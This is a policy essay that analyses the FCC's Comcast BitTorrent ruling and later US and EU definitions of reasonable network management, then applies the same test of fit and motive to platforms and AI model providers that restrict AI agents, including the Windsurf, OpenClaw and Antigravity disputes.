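Comcast argued that it had only delayed transfers and never blocked them. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that a reset ends a session for good and that any later attempt is a new session. By Comcast's reasoning, he said, nobody could ever block a telephone call, only delay it. The FCC agreed with Peha but added that the distinction didn't matter, because the practice had significantly impeded what customers could do either way.

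Comcast had to show that the practice served a critically important interest and was carefully tailored to it. The FCC majority set the standard this high because a provider that singles out particular applications can easily turn the practice against competitors. It cited constitutional law, under which a state that discriminates against trade from other states must prove that no neutral measure would serve its purpose as well. It rejected Free Press's proposal that the FCC treat all interference with a particular application as unreasonable. The majority assumed, without deciding, that easing congestion was important enough, so the remaining question was whether the practice was carefully tailored to that purpose.

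### Too broad and too narrow

A rule is overinclusive if it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive if it misses conduct that is just as harmful. Comcast's practice was both. The FCC found three ways in which it was too broad:

- **It caught light users.** The equipment looked at which program a customer was using, so someone sending one small file could lose the connection. EFF saw no sign that it picked out heavy users.
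- **It ran at all hours.** Cutting off an upload on a quiet line relieves nobody.
- **It covered too wide an area.** The FCC thought that some of the equipment served whole districts, so customers on a clear line could suffer because of traffic elsewhere.

The finding about area is the weakest. Topolski estimated the equipment's position from a counter in each packet that drops by one at every router, and calculated that the packets had passed through four routers before Comcast cut the connection. Comcast replied that the counter could not show where its equipment was. Bowling swore that the devices typically stood next to the hub that connects a neighbourhood's modems, although one device sometimes managed two small hubs. The FCC did not inspect the equipment, and did not need to, because Comcast had admitted that the system ignored the time of day and the overall level of congestion.

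The practice was too narrow because a customer could send enormous amounts of data at the busiest hour without interference, as long as she used a different program. Peha compared blaming BitTorrent for congestion to blaming a traffic jam on the blue cars. Removing them might well end the jam, but every car on the road contributes to it.

Comcast answered this criticism better than the others. It argued that treating different things differently is not discrimination, and that peer-to-peer programs are different because they can run unattended all day and use whatever capacity is available. According to Bowling, 6% to 7% of customers used these programs in a given week, and the programs produced about half of all upstream traffic. That share also counts against Comcast, because a measure aimed at congestion left the other half of the traffic alone.

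Overinclusion and underinclusion can have different causes. Overinclusion often comes from a cheap or clumsy tool, and the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, described equipment of Sandvine's type as an inexpensive, blunt way to cut peer-to-peer traffic. Underinclusion is more suspicious when a company's rule misses the company's own conduct. The traffic that Comcast's restriction missed was mostly other people's, so its underinclusion is weaker evidence of a commercial motive.

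### Alternatives and disclosure

The FCC named three measures that would have fitted better: charging the heaviest users for going over a limit, slowing those users down whatever program they ran, and working with the makers of peer-to-peer software. Comcast replied that customers had not accepted metered charges and that such charges did not deal directly with congestion. *Comcast was right, FCC was wrong*, a blog post, supports the second point on technical grounds, arguing that people respond to a monthly cap over a month, whereas networks become overloaded within milliseconds.

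That is a sound objection to caps, but it doesn't apply to slowing heavy users when the line is full. Comcast's own defence included a similar example. In its February comments, it listed other providers that managed traffic, including the British company Virgin Media, which slowed customers who moved unusually large amounts of data between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m.

Comcast then adopted such a measure itself. In March 2008, under an agreement with BitTorrent's makers, it promised to stop targeting particular programs by the end of the year. The replacement, as Next TV's *Comcast Provides FCC with Network-Management Info* describes it, temporarily gives lower priority to traffic from subscribers who have sent a lot of data in the past few minutes, and delays that traffic only if their part of the network is congested. It applies to heavy users whatever program they use. The change shows that Comcast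 could deal with congestion without singling out BitTorrent, though it does not prove that Comcast could have bought or built the system when it first installed Sandvine's equipment. Comcast has since kept to this approach. In its *Xfinity Internet Broadband Disclosures*, it promises not to block or slow particular protocols except to prevent spam, attacks and identity theft.

The FCC treated secrecy as a separate harm. Customers whose transfers failed tended to blame BitTorrent, which harmed a competing product a second time. Customers who did not know that their provider was interfering also had no reason to switch to a more open one. Comcast pointed to contract terms that mentioned "speed and upstream and downstream rate limitations", but nobody could have learned from those words that it treated one kind of program worse than others. The FCC called willingness to disclose a hallmark of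 a reasonable practice. Comcast's worry about evasion justifies keeping some technical details private, but not hiding the practice itself.

The FCC did not fine Comcast but gave it 30 days to disclose what equipment it had used, where, and in what circumstances, and to file a plan for ending the practice by the end of the year. If Comcast failed to do so, an order to stop would take effect automatically.

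### The case for Comcast

Both dissenting commissioners thought that the FCC should have stayed out of the dispute. Deborah Taylor Tate argued that the agency had done its job as a mediator once Comcast and BitTorrent settled. She also feared that requiring careful tailoring would discourage providers from acting against viruses, spam and illegal content. The majority left providers free to block illegal content, but her worry about malware also applies to AI agents, where the threat is often an attacker who adapts.

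*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell* contains most of the legal objections. McDowell argued that the 2005 policy statement was not an enforceable rule, that the FCC should have written rules before punishing anyone, and that courts had reserved such a strict test for governments that infringe people's basic rights. He also thought the evidence was thin. The record held three apparently unsigned declarations for the complainants, some press reports, and a Comcast employee's declaration that contradicted them, and the FCC had not investigated the matter itself. He and Tate had received the latest draft, about half of it new or changed, at 7 p.m. the evening before.

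Martin answered that the FCC had questioned Comcast in writing, held two public hearings and received more than 6,500 comments. None of this was an inspection, and McDowell was right that the FCC had left some facts unsettled. His objection matters less for the central finding, because the evidence that the system ran at all hours included Comcast's own admission.

McDowell's argument about motive is his strongest. If Comcast had wanted to hurt rival video services, he asked, why did it leave YouTube alone when Americans were downloading more than eleven billion internet videos a month? Comcast made a similar argument about phone calls. It sold a telephone service of its own, and its traffic management helped the competing services Vonage and Skype, which suffer badly from congestion. It also interfered only with uploads, the scarce direction on a cable network. (Every upload is someone else's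 download, so the practice still affected people who were trying to watch something.)

These facts suggest that Comcast would probably have limited peer-to-peer traffic even if it had no video to sell, and many providers in other countries did limit it. It is less clear whether Comcast would have chosen so crude a method or hidden it for so long. The majority never answered McDowell on motive and did not have to, because a company with honest intentions can still fail the test of fit it applied. The FCC decided only that the practice was unreasonable, so people who cite the case as proof of pretext overstate the decision.

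### What the court decided

Comcast obeyed the order and appealed. On 6 April 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw the order out because the FCC had lacked the authority to issue it. Congress had given the agency no express power over internet providers' network management, so the FCC relied on its "ancillary" power to do what its other duties require. It pointed mainly to Congress's statements of national internet policy. Tatel (2010), writing for the court in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that policy statements do not by themselves create such duties.

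Comcast also argued that parts of the order were so badly reasoned as to be arbitrary, but the court ruled only on the FCC's authority, so it neither approved nor rejected the test of fit. Comcast described its goal as clearing its name, according to Next TV's *D.C. Appeals Court Vacates FCC's BitTorrent Decision*, but the ruling did not clear it. The order has no legal force today, and the FCC later put the exception for network management into formal rules with different wording. As a way of reasoning about a restriction, the 2008 test does not depend on the FCC's powers.

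### The same steps for a platform that blocks an agent

To establish harm, the agent's user or maker would have to show that the platform stops the agent from doing something lawful that the user wants done. This is easy with United, which put its ban in writing, but harder with Amtrak, where a failed booking might be an accident. The complainant would need repeated attempts from several accounts, much as AP tested connections around the country. The platform would then have to explain the restriction.

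Comcast at least named a specific problem. A platform that cites only "security" or "system integrity" hasn't given a reason that anyone can test. Schwab's concern about shared passwords is specific and plainly important.

A rule fits its reason poorly if it also bans harmless conduct. A ban justified by server load should exempt an agent that makes three requests a day. A ban justified by mistaken purchases should exempt an agent that only reads timetables, or one whose user approves each order, but United's ban does not make these exceptions. Banning some harmless conduct is easier to defend here than it was for Comcast. Comcast could wait for congestion to appear before acting, because congestion is measurable and temporary, but a bank needs to act before a theft happens. A demand for a very tight fit therefore suits limits on traffic better than limits on moving money.

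One way to test a restriction is to look for harmful conduct that it misses. If a brokerage blocks AI agents because they use clients' passwords, it should also block budgeting apps that do the same. Exceptions for the platform's own product, such as a shopping assistant that reads the same reviews as the agents the platform blocks, deserve more suspicion than anything Comcast's system missed, because the platform profits from them directly.

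The platform would have to explain why a milder measure, such as a separate key for each agent, a spending cap or a confirmation screen, would not be enough. It helps to check what other companies with the same problem have done. Virgin Media's evening limits showed that Comcast had a milder option, and Robinhood's rules may show the same for Schwab.

When a platform blocks an agent, it should tell the user that it did so and why, so that she doesn't blame the agent. The platform can keep its detection methods private, but it should keep a dated record of the reasons it gives. If it banned an agent over shared passwords and the agent's maker then adopted a separate key, the platform should end the ban or explain what else is wrong. A reason first given at that point may be true, but the platform should expect people to ask why it didn't mention it earlier.

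## How net neutrality rules word the exception for network management

The FCC had no written definition of reasonable network management when it judged Comcast in 2008. It wrote one in 2010, revised it in 2015 and returned to the 2015 version in 2024. The European Union adopted its own wording in 2015. Each definition was meant to let a company protect its system without letting it pass off other aims as protection. Platforms that block AI agents raise the same problem. The definitions share most of their elements and differ mainly in how much discretion they leave the company.

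### From fit to motive

The 2010 US rules, published in the Federal Register (2011), defined a network management practice as reasonable if it was "appropriate and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose", taking into account the type of network. Legitimate purposes included security, stopping traffic that users did not want, and easing congestion.

The FCC moved away from the "carefully tailored" test it had applied to Comcast because it thought the wording would restrict engineers too much. It also worried that readers would import the very demanding test that American courts use when a law burdens a basic right. Providers no longer had to find the narrowest measure theoretically available. This was sensible, because an engineer responding to an attack can't be expected to prove that no narrower filter exists.

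But a practice can be well tailored to a technical purpose and still exist for a commercial reason. In 2015 the FCC addressed this by adding a condition that a practice counted as network management only if it had a "primarily technical network management justification", which excluded "other business practices" (Federal Register, 2015). The provider had to show its technical motive before the FCC would consider the exception. The FCC's example of a practice that would fail was giving similar users different levels of access solely because they bought different plans.

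The FCC readopted this definition in 2024 and explained why it was not enough for a practice to be tailored to a technical purpose. It quoted the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had pointed out that even a nakedly anticompetitive practice has some technical purpose, such as slowing a rival's traffic. A practice could be perfectly tailored to that purpose. The equipment maker Ericsson objected that technical and business reasons often go together, so the definition set up a false choice. The FCC answered that a practice need only be *primarily* technical. It added that a practice outside the exception may still be legal under the ordinary rules on blocking and slowing.

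The word "primarily" provides a workable but rough test for mixed motives. A provider could have a mainly technical reason for acting and still act more harshly than it would have if the affected company were not a rival. The tailoring requirement is needed to rule out that excess. Evidence about tailoring also helps show purpose. Few companies write down a wish to hurt a competitor, so a regulator will usually infer the main purpose from when the measure runs and whom it affects.

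### Measures that ignore the application

All three American texts favour "application-agnostic" measures, meaning those that don't depend on which program or service the traffic belongs to. The FCC's 2010 example was a provider that gives more bandwidth during congestion to subscribers who have recently used less. Such a measure can't be aimed at a rival, so nobody has to investigate why the provider adopted it. For congestion, the 2015 and 2024 guidance added two checks: whether the measure runs only during congestion, and whether it depends on the user's demand at that time.

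User control also counted in a practice's favour. If a subscriber chooses which of her applications get priority, the provider gains no leverage over the companies that make them.

Security rarely allows this kind of neutrality, because a filter has to pick out the harmful traffic. The 2010 order therefore asked more of a provider that singled out an application as harmful to the network. The provider had to be ready with a "substantive explanation", for example that the traffic was part of an attack on particular equipment or exploited a known weakness. If a filter also caught legitimate traffic, the provider was to review periodically whether it still needed the filter, and to let users opt out if possible. The FCC suggested that a user whose computer failed a security check could escape the block by updating the operating system or installing a firewall. A platform could likewise lift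 its block on an agent once the maker fixes the fault.

The FCC was stricter about claims of public safety. In 2015 and 2024 it let providers meet the needs of police, emergency services and national security authorities only when those authorities asked. It said the provision would become a loophole if providers could invoke it without such a request.

### The European closed list

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) requires providers to treat all traffic equally, with exceptions at two levels. The ordinary level is reasonable traffic management. Measures at this level must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate, must not monitor the specific content of the traffic, and must not last longer than necessary. They may treat categories of traffic differently only because the categories have different technical needs, not because of "commercial considerations".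 For example, a provider may move voice calls ahead of file downloads because a delay that disrupts a call does not harm a download.

Anything harsher, such as blocking or slowing a particular application, is banned unless it is necessary for one of three aims, and then only for as long as it is necessary:

- **Legal duties.** The provider is complying with legislation, a court order or an order from a public authority.
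- **Security.** The provider is preserving the integrity and security of the network, of services carried on it, or of users' equipment.
- **Congestion.** The provider is preventing congestion that is about to happen, or reducing congestion that is exceptional or temporary, and it treats equivalent categories of traffic equally.

The regulation's preamble describes exceptional congestion as unpredictable and unavoidable, as when a cable breaks. Temporary congestion may be predictable, but it does not recur so often that expanding capacity would be economically justified. A provider whose network is repeatedly congested for long periods can't use the exception and should expand its network. Only the congestion exception requires equal treatment, so a security measure may single out one kind of traffic if necessary.

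| Element | FCC, 2010 | FCC, 2015 and 2024 | EU, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A legitimate network management purpose | Primarily technical, with other business practices excluded | Technical needs of categories of traffic, never commercial considerations |
| Fit | Appropriate and tailored | Primarily used for the purpose and tailored to it | Proportionate, and strictly necessary for blocking or slowing an application |
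| Singling out an application | Security grounds need a substantive explanation | Possible, but neutral measures are more likely to pass | Banned outside the three exceptions |
| List of purposes | Open | Open | Closed |
| Duration | Periodic review of some security filters | For congestion, whether the measure stops when the congestion does | No longer than necessary |

In 2015 the FCC rejected a proposal close to the European approach. The proposal would have allowed network management only if it was temporary, responded to exceptional circumstances, and was proportionate to a specific problem. The FCC saw no need for such limits and feared that a detailed definition would soon be out of date.

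National regulators enforce the European rules and can require a provider to submit its justification for any measure. They work from guidelines issued by BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators. The guidelines are recommendations, but regulators must take "utmost account" of them (BEREC, 2022). To be proportionate under the guidelines, a measure must have a legitimate aim, there must be evidence that it will achieve that aim, and there must be no equally effective alternative that interferes less.

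The guidelines are most useful on security, where a time limit might seem unworkable because attacks never stop. They allow a provider to monitor for threats continuously but to block traffic only when it has detected a concrete threat. They also warn that a provider could use the broad idea of security to get around the regulation, so regulators should ask for proper justification. RTR, the Austrian regulator, refers readers to a 2018 guideline from the EU's cybersecurity agency on judging security measures under Article 3(3).

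A bank that followed the European model could monitor every agent that logs in, but would block one only when it saw a specific danger, such as the use of stolen passwords. The model fits less well where a single failure is ruinous, because a bank that waits for a concrete threat before stopping a transfer of someone's savings may act too late.

### Calls, tethering and a video app

Madison River, a small American telephone company, blocked its internet customers from using Vonage, which sold cheap phone calls over the internet. Vonage complained, and in March 2005 Madison River settled with the FCC, paying $15,000 and promising not to block such calls. No written exception for network management existed yet, and the FCC relied on the law governing telephone companies. The published settlement gives no technical reason for the block, and congestion would have been a weak justification because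 a phone call uses very little capacity. Madison River also sold phone calls. This is the clearest case of exclusion among the disputes here, though it was never proved because the company settled.

In 2012, when Apple made FaceTime video calls available over mobile networks, AT&T allowed them only for customers on its new shared data plans. It cited an overriding concern about the effect on its network. It also argued that the FCC's rule against blocking rival calling applications did not cover one that came installed on the phone.

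The concern was plausible, since video calls use a lot of data and nobody knew how popular they would be. But a FaceTime call puts the same load on a cell tower whichever plan the caller has. AT&T also let customers on the older plans use other video calling applications, and its competitors Verizon and Sprint allowed FaceTime on all their plans. It therefore seems more likely that AT&T wanted to move customers onto the new plans than that it feared overload. Free Press and two other groups announced that they would file a formal complaint. AT&T began to relax the limit that November and dropped it in stages over the following year, so the FCC never ruled. Under the 2015 definition, the restriction would probably not have counted as network management at all, because it depended on the customer's plan.

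Verizon's dispute concerned tethering, or using a phone to connect a laptop to the internet. Verizon charged extra for it, but customers could avoid the charge by installing a tethering application. After Verizon asked, Google hid these applications from Verizon's customers in its Android app store. Verizon said the fee reflected the additional data a tethered laptop can use. That doesn't justify the fee for customers who pay by the gigabyte, because they already pay for the data their laptops use.

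This case was easier because Verizon had bought airwaves under a special rule that required it to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice. The rule's only technical exception was for published standards reasonably necessary to manage or protect the network, and once a complainant had made an initial case, Verizon had to prove that its standards were reasonable. Verizon settled in July 2012, paid $1.25 million, let customers on usage-based plans tether at no extra charge, and told Google that it no longer objected to the applications. A published standard is a useful safeguard because it commits a company to its reason before anyone has complained.

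### AT&T's "unlimited" customers

In October 2011, AT&T began slowing the connections of customers on its old unlimited plans once they had used a certain amount of data in a month, in some cases as little as two gigabytes. It presented this as a way to manage fast-growing demand for mobile data, and it had warned customers in general terms beforehand.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued AT&T in 2014, alleging that it had slowed data for at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times, often by 80% to 90%. According to the complaint, AT&T kept speeds low for the rest of the billing month whether or not the network was busy, and did not slow customers on limited plans, however much data they used. Researchers who ran focus groups for AT&T had advised it to say little about the practice. The FCC separately proposed a $100 million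 fine in 2015, alleging that AT&T had misled customers about what "unlimited" meant.

A measure that spares equally heavy users on other plans and continues when the network is quiet is a poor way to relieve congestion. The pattern is consistent with a company regretting that it sold unlimited data. AT&T could reply that customers on limited plans already had a reason to use less, since they paid for going over. That explains why it treated the groups differently, but not why it slowed anyone when the network was quiet. In 2015 AT&T switched to slowing heavy users only at congested times and places, which showed, as Comcast's replacement system had, that the restrictions could be matched more closely to congestion. AT&T settled with the FTC for $60 million in 2019.

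Both agencies pursued AT&T over what it had told customers, so none of these American disputes produced a ruling on what the network management exception means.

### Telenor Magyarország

Europe's highest court did rule on its text. Telenor's Hungarian company sold two mobile packages, MyChat and MyMusic. Data used by certain popular messaging or music services did not count towards the customer's allowance. When the allowance ran out, Telenor kept those services running at normal speed and blocked or slowed everything else. The Hungarian regulator ordered it to stop.

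Telenor defended the packages as terms its customers had agreed to, not as protection for its network. It argued that the regulator could forbid them only after assessing their effect on the market. In September 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. It held that the slowing was commercial rather than based on the technical needs of the traffic, and that a commercial measure that discriminates between applications breaks Article 3(3) whatever its effects. The court also held that a customer's agreement could not make such a measure lawful.

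The case shows why a closed list is easier to enforce. The regulator did not have to measure congestion or search for a motive, because an exhausted allowance is not one of the three permitted reasons for restricting traffic. But the rule also forbids packages that some customers liked and that may have done little harm. Such a rule suits internet access, where a customer has few providers to choose from, better than it would suit a restaurant site.

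### What Wehe measured

Disputes like these reach regulators only if someone notices the slowing. David Choffnes, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues built a phone app called Wehe that lets people check for it. The app replays a recording of real traffic from a service such as YouTube or Netflix between a test server and the phone. It then replays the same recording with the contents scrambled, so that the network's equipment can't recognise the service. Both replays have the same size and timing, and they run over the same connection moments apart. If the recognisable version is consistently slower and the difference is statistically significant, the provider is probably slowing that service.

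The team's main study, published in 2019, used just over a million tests by about 126,000 people on the networks of 2,735 providers. It found 30 providers in seven countries that treated services differently. Most large American mobile companies were slowing at least some video.

The slowing did not follow congestion. It appeared at all hours, including times when few people use their phones. Speeds on a crowded network vary from minute to minute, but the slowed tests clustered at a fixed ceiling. On AT&T and T-Mobile, that ceiling was about 1.5 megabits per second, enough for DVD-quality video. The companies also treated video services inconsistently. AT&T slowed YouTube and Netflix but not Amazon's video service, while T-Mobile slowed Amazon's but hardly slowed Vimeo.

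Wehe can't measure how busy a mast is, so the time of day serves as a proxy. The people who install the app are not a random sample, although that matters less when each person's phone supplies its own comparison. The carriers' better argument was that customers had chosen cheaper plans with lower video quality. Many had, and the difference is often hard to see on a small screen. But under the 2015 definition, a limit that depends on the customer's plan is a business practice rather than network management, so the carriers would have had to justify it under the ordinary rules.

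The uneven treatment of video services may be accidental rather than favouritism. Network equipment identifies a service by features of its traffic, such as the name of its server, and may miss a service whose features it hasn't been set up to recognise. A small company could gain or lose from this without anyone at the carrier having decided to treat it differently. This is a strong practical argument for neutral measures, since a carrier that slows every heavy user equally doesn't have to keep a list of services up to date.

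### Did the rules discourage useful management?

Critics of the American rules think they made engineers too cautious. Simington (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, makes this case most fully. He argues that some applications need speed far more than others. A few milliseconds' delay ruins a video call or the control of a drone but makes no difference to an email, so everyone benefits if providers give priority to the traffic that needs it. Yet the FCC preferred measures that ignore the application and did not make clear whether it allowed this kind of priority. It also banned providers from selling priority. Simington compared the ban to forbidding the post office to charge more for overnight delivery. Every sender would then claim that their parcel was urgent, and the post office would have to decide which ones were. He also argued that the legal risk created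 by vague exceptions deters companies even from what the rules allow.

The FCC replied that a case-by-case approach gives more freedom than a fixed list, and that a provider in doubt could ask for an advisory opinion before launching anything. Supporters also pointed out that the rules left room for services with special needs. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) wrote that providers could still offer separate capacity for remote surgery or a farmer's remote-controlled tractors, but could not use the special-needs label to sell a fast lane to video conferencing, which works on the ordinary internet.

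Simington is right about the uncertainty. The law firm alert *FCC Reinstates Net Neutrality Rules* notes that in 2024 the FCC declined to decide whether network slicing, which divides a mobile network into parts with different performance, was inherently inside or outside the rules. The agency promised instead to watch how providers used slicing. That gives an engineer planning a new service little guidance, and an advisory opinion helps a large company with lawyers more than a small one.

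It is hard to establish how much useful network management the rules prevented, because features that were never launched leave no record. The available evidence is about investment. The FCC reanalyzed the one rigorous study whose data it could readily obtain, using corrected figures, and found that its announcement of stricter broadband regulation had no significant effect on investment. But the FCC was checking its own critics' work, and the finding doesn't show whether engineers dropped good ideas.

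Simington also called the rules a solution in search of a problem, because the FCC had identified no major anticompetitive conduct in how providers routed traffic over the previous decade. Wehe's results weaken this argument without refuting it. They show that carriers widely slowed particular services in ways congestion doesn't explain, but they don't show that the carriers meant to hurt a competitor.

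The European text handles his example of the video call better, because it expressly allows a provider to favour categories of traffic with stricter technical needs. That permission drew the opposite complaint. TorrentFreak's *Europe's Net Neutrality Doesn't Ban BitTorrent and VPN Throttling* (2016) reported fears that providers could still slow file-sharing under the guise of network management. The risk is real because the provider decides what belongs in each category, but it must be able to defend its categories on technical grounds, which a regulator's engineers can check far more easily than a motive.

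### The law now

The American definition is not in force federally today. The Sixth Circuit set aside the whole 2024 order on 2 January 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*). The court held that broadband companies offer an "information service" under the Communications Act, and that the FCC can't impose net neutrality on them as if they were telephone companies. It interpreted the statute itself, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision had ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. It expressly did not consider whether the order was arbitrary, so it did not rule on the exception, the "primarily technical" condition or the charge of vagueness. Another panel had already suspended the order, and its rules never took effect.

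Unless Congress acts, the FCC will generally not directly regulate home or mobile broadband, according to Inside Global Tech. The groups that had defended the rules decided in August 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* explains that the FCC's 2018 order still requires providers to disclose their network practices. Of the states it lists with their own rules, California and Washington regulate every provider operating there, while Colorado, Maine, Oregon and Vermont set conditions for providers that contract with the state.

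California's 2018 law keeps the FCC's 2015 wording, which requires a practice to be tailored and to have a primarily technical justification. It also makes the FCC's preference for neutral measures part of the definition, so a practice must be as application-agnostic as possible. A federal appeals court refused to block the law in 2022. Because providers' networks usually cross state lines, the law may also shape practice elsewhere.

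In the EU, providers must still justify any blocking or slowing of a particular application under one of the three exceptions in Article 3(3). In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would move the open internet rules into a single telecoms law and keep their principles. The Act would also add a way to clarify how the rules apply to new kinds of service, in response to the same uncertainty that Simington complained of. Article 3(3) applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

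## Applying the network rule to AI model providers

Net neutrality rules apply to the companies that carry data. An agent also depends on the company that runs its AI model, which often sells its own agent. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, January 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes requiring model providers to treat similar customers alike and not to favor their own products.

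### The proposal

OpenAI and Anthropic sell products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also sell outside developers access to the underlying models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on Claude is Anthropic's customer, and it also becomes Anthropic's competitor once Anthropic sells legal tools. Ramzanali and Rajan start from this conflict of interest.

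They add that developers have few suppliers to choose from. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic took 40% of 2025 spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The leader has changed, since OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary leaders, which they call a serial monopoly, may be as harmful as a permanent one, because a few months' lead is hard for rivals to make up in a fast-moving industry. They want Congress to pass a law because they think antitrust suits are too slow and deal with only one company at a time.

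Their draft statute would bind anyone who offers a foundation model, meaning a model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and anyone who controls such a provider. It has no size threshold, and its definition of a model is broad enough to include a spam filter. This breadth is odd because every reason they give concerns gatekeepers.

The draft bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or model versions. Most of that wording comes from the 1934 law on telephone companies. Providers could still sell different tiers of service at different prices, but they could not:

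- bundle a model with a product that it doesn't need;
- give their affiliates priority when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or for using several;
- use an app's private business data to compete with it.

They would also have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusals.

The exceptions cover sanctioned or hostile foreign entities, compliance with the law, and security. The security clause has a drafting error: as worded, it only avoids requiring providers to guard against fraud or security incidents, when Ramzanali and Rajan evidently meant to permit them to do so. Congress could fix that in one line. The clause also lacks any condition like the FCC's requirement that a measure be tailored and primarily technical, which would be harder to add. Without such a condition, a provider could cite security to justify almost any refusal.

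Brookings' commentary *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) supports the rule and adds evidence from the providers' contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build "a competing product or service" without its approval, which could cover a coding or legal app. Brookings treats Google's and OpenAI's policies as similar, but the clauses it quotes from them mention only competing models. Brookings would still let providers sell applications, because they bring real skill to the market. It doubts that current antitrust law would help excluded developers, since the law often allows companies to refuse to deal with rivals, and it does not expect Congress to act soon.

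### Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. Its default model was a version of Claude that Windsurf had adapted. In April 2025 OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would end the company's access to Claude models within five days.

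An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a reporter at a conference two days after the notice that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users, who had no say in the sale, left for competitors. Other start-ups worried that Anthropic might do the same to them.

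Anthropic may well have been short of capacity, but a shortage doesn't explain why it chose to restrict Windsurf. Kaplan's public answer does, so this was closer to an open refusal to supply a rival than to a pretext.

Ramzanali and Rajan suspect that Anthropic also wanted to protect its own coding agent, Claude Code. Later events suggest that this mattered less. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf was offering Claude models again, and its default model was based on Claude. Anthropic had as much reason to protect Claude Code from Cognition as from Windsurf. (The evidence isn't conclusive, because Windsurf may have bought Claude through a cloud company that resells it.)

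Anthropic's other refusals also affected companies that build rival models. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used the model to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it stopped xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. According to Brookings, xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model.

### OpenClaw and Claude subscriptions

OpenClaw lets a user run an agent around the clock on a model of her choice. A Claude user can pay Anthropic through the API, which charges by the token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes), or through a subscription, which cost between $20 and $200 a month in early 2026. Many OpenClaw users connected their agents to subscriptions. The Next Web (2026) estimated that one agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Over a month, even the lower figure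 is 150 times the price of the top plan. The estimate must describe an extreme case, because the plans had usage limits. It also overstates Anthropic's costs, because API prices presumably include a profit.

On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover the use of outside agent tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He added that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and its API. VentureBeat (2026) reports his technical explanation that Anthropic's own tools save computing power by reusing text the model has already processed, while outside tools often processed it again. OpenClaw still worked with Claude for anyone who paid API prices, so the change raised the price of using it with Claude rather than banning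 it.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, objected mainly to inconsistent messages from Anthropic. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cherny had publicly allowed OpenClaw to run through Claude Code's command line. Steinberger relied on that and switched off features that used too many tokens, but he found that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's instructions. Steinberger works for a competitor, but another commenter described the same blocking, and several people who didn't use OpenClaw complained that they couldn't tell what the rules were.

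In May Anthropic announced a compromise under which subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 from 15 June, to spend on outside tools at API prices. Theo Browne, a developer with a large YouTube following, said this would cut some people's usage 25-fold. The credit would also have covered Claude Code when it ran unattended. Anthropic was therefore going to meter its own product for the same behaviour, which supports its explanation.

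But the plan also covered some uses that cost no more to serve. The makers of the code editor Zed told users that running Claude Code inside Zed would draw on the credit. A programmer typing requests to Claude Code in Zed works at the same speed as one using Anthropic's own interface, and presumably runs the same Anthropic software. Computing costs don't explain why only the Zed user should pay by the token.

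Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. It wrote in its help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that use through outside apps still counted towards subscription limits. Three weeks later, the blog post Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described signing in to Pi, an outside coding agent, with a Claude plan and seeing a warning that such tools were billed per token. Both statements could be true if the help page referred to apps built on Anthropic's own agent software and the warning referred to tools that bypass it, but few users could have worked that out. Under Anthropic's terms as of November, outside developers may not route requests through a customer's plan log-in, and the company may enforce this without notice.

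Anthropic gave the same basic reason throughout, and the costs were real. But it drew the line poorly, and customers had to piece together the rules from social media posts.

### Google Antigravity

Google faced the same practice in February and responded more harshly. Subscribers paying up to $250 a month had connected OpenClaw to their log-in for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google suspended many of them from Antigravity, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that it sent no warning emails. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, was the chief executive of Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off. He said that "malicious usage" had degraded the service for everyone else, and that in many of the blocked accounts over 90% of the traffic was not use of Antigravity. In a post quoted by HEAL Security, Mohan said that Google had blocked access only to Antigravity, not to customers' other Google services.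 Some users disputed this. DeepakNess, in *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw*, repeats a claim that Google was closing whole accounts, and Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* mentions reports of temporary trouble with Gmail.

VentureBeat pointed out that the crackdown came a week after OpenAI announced it had hired Steinberger, so Google was also cutting off a tool with ties to its main rival. The timing suggests an exclusionary motive, but a surge in traffic also explains the timing, and Anthropic restricted the same tool for similar reasons.

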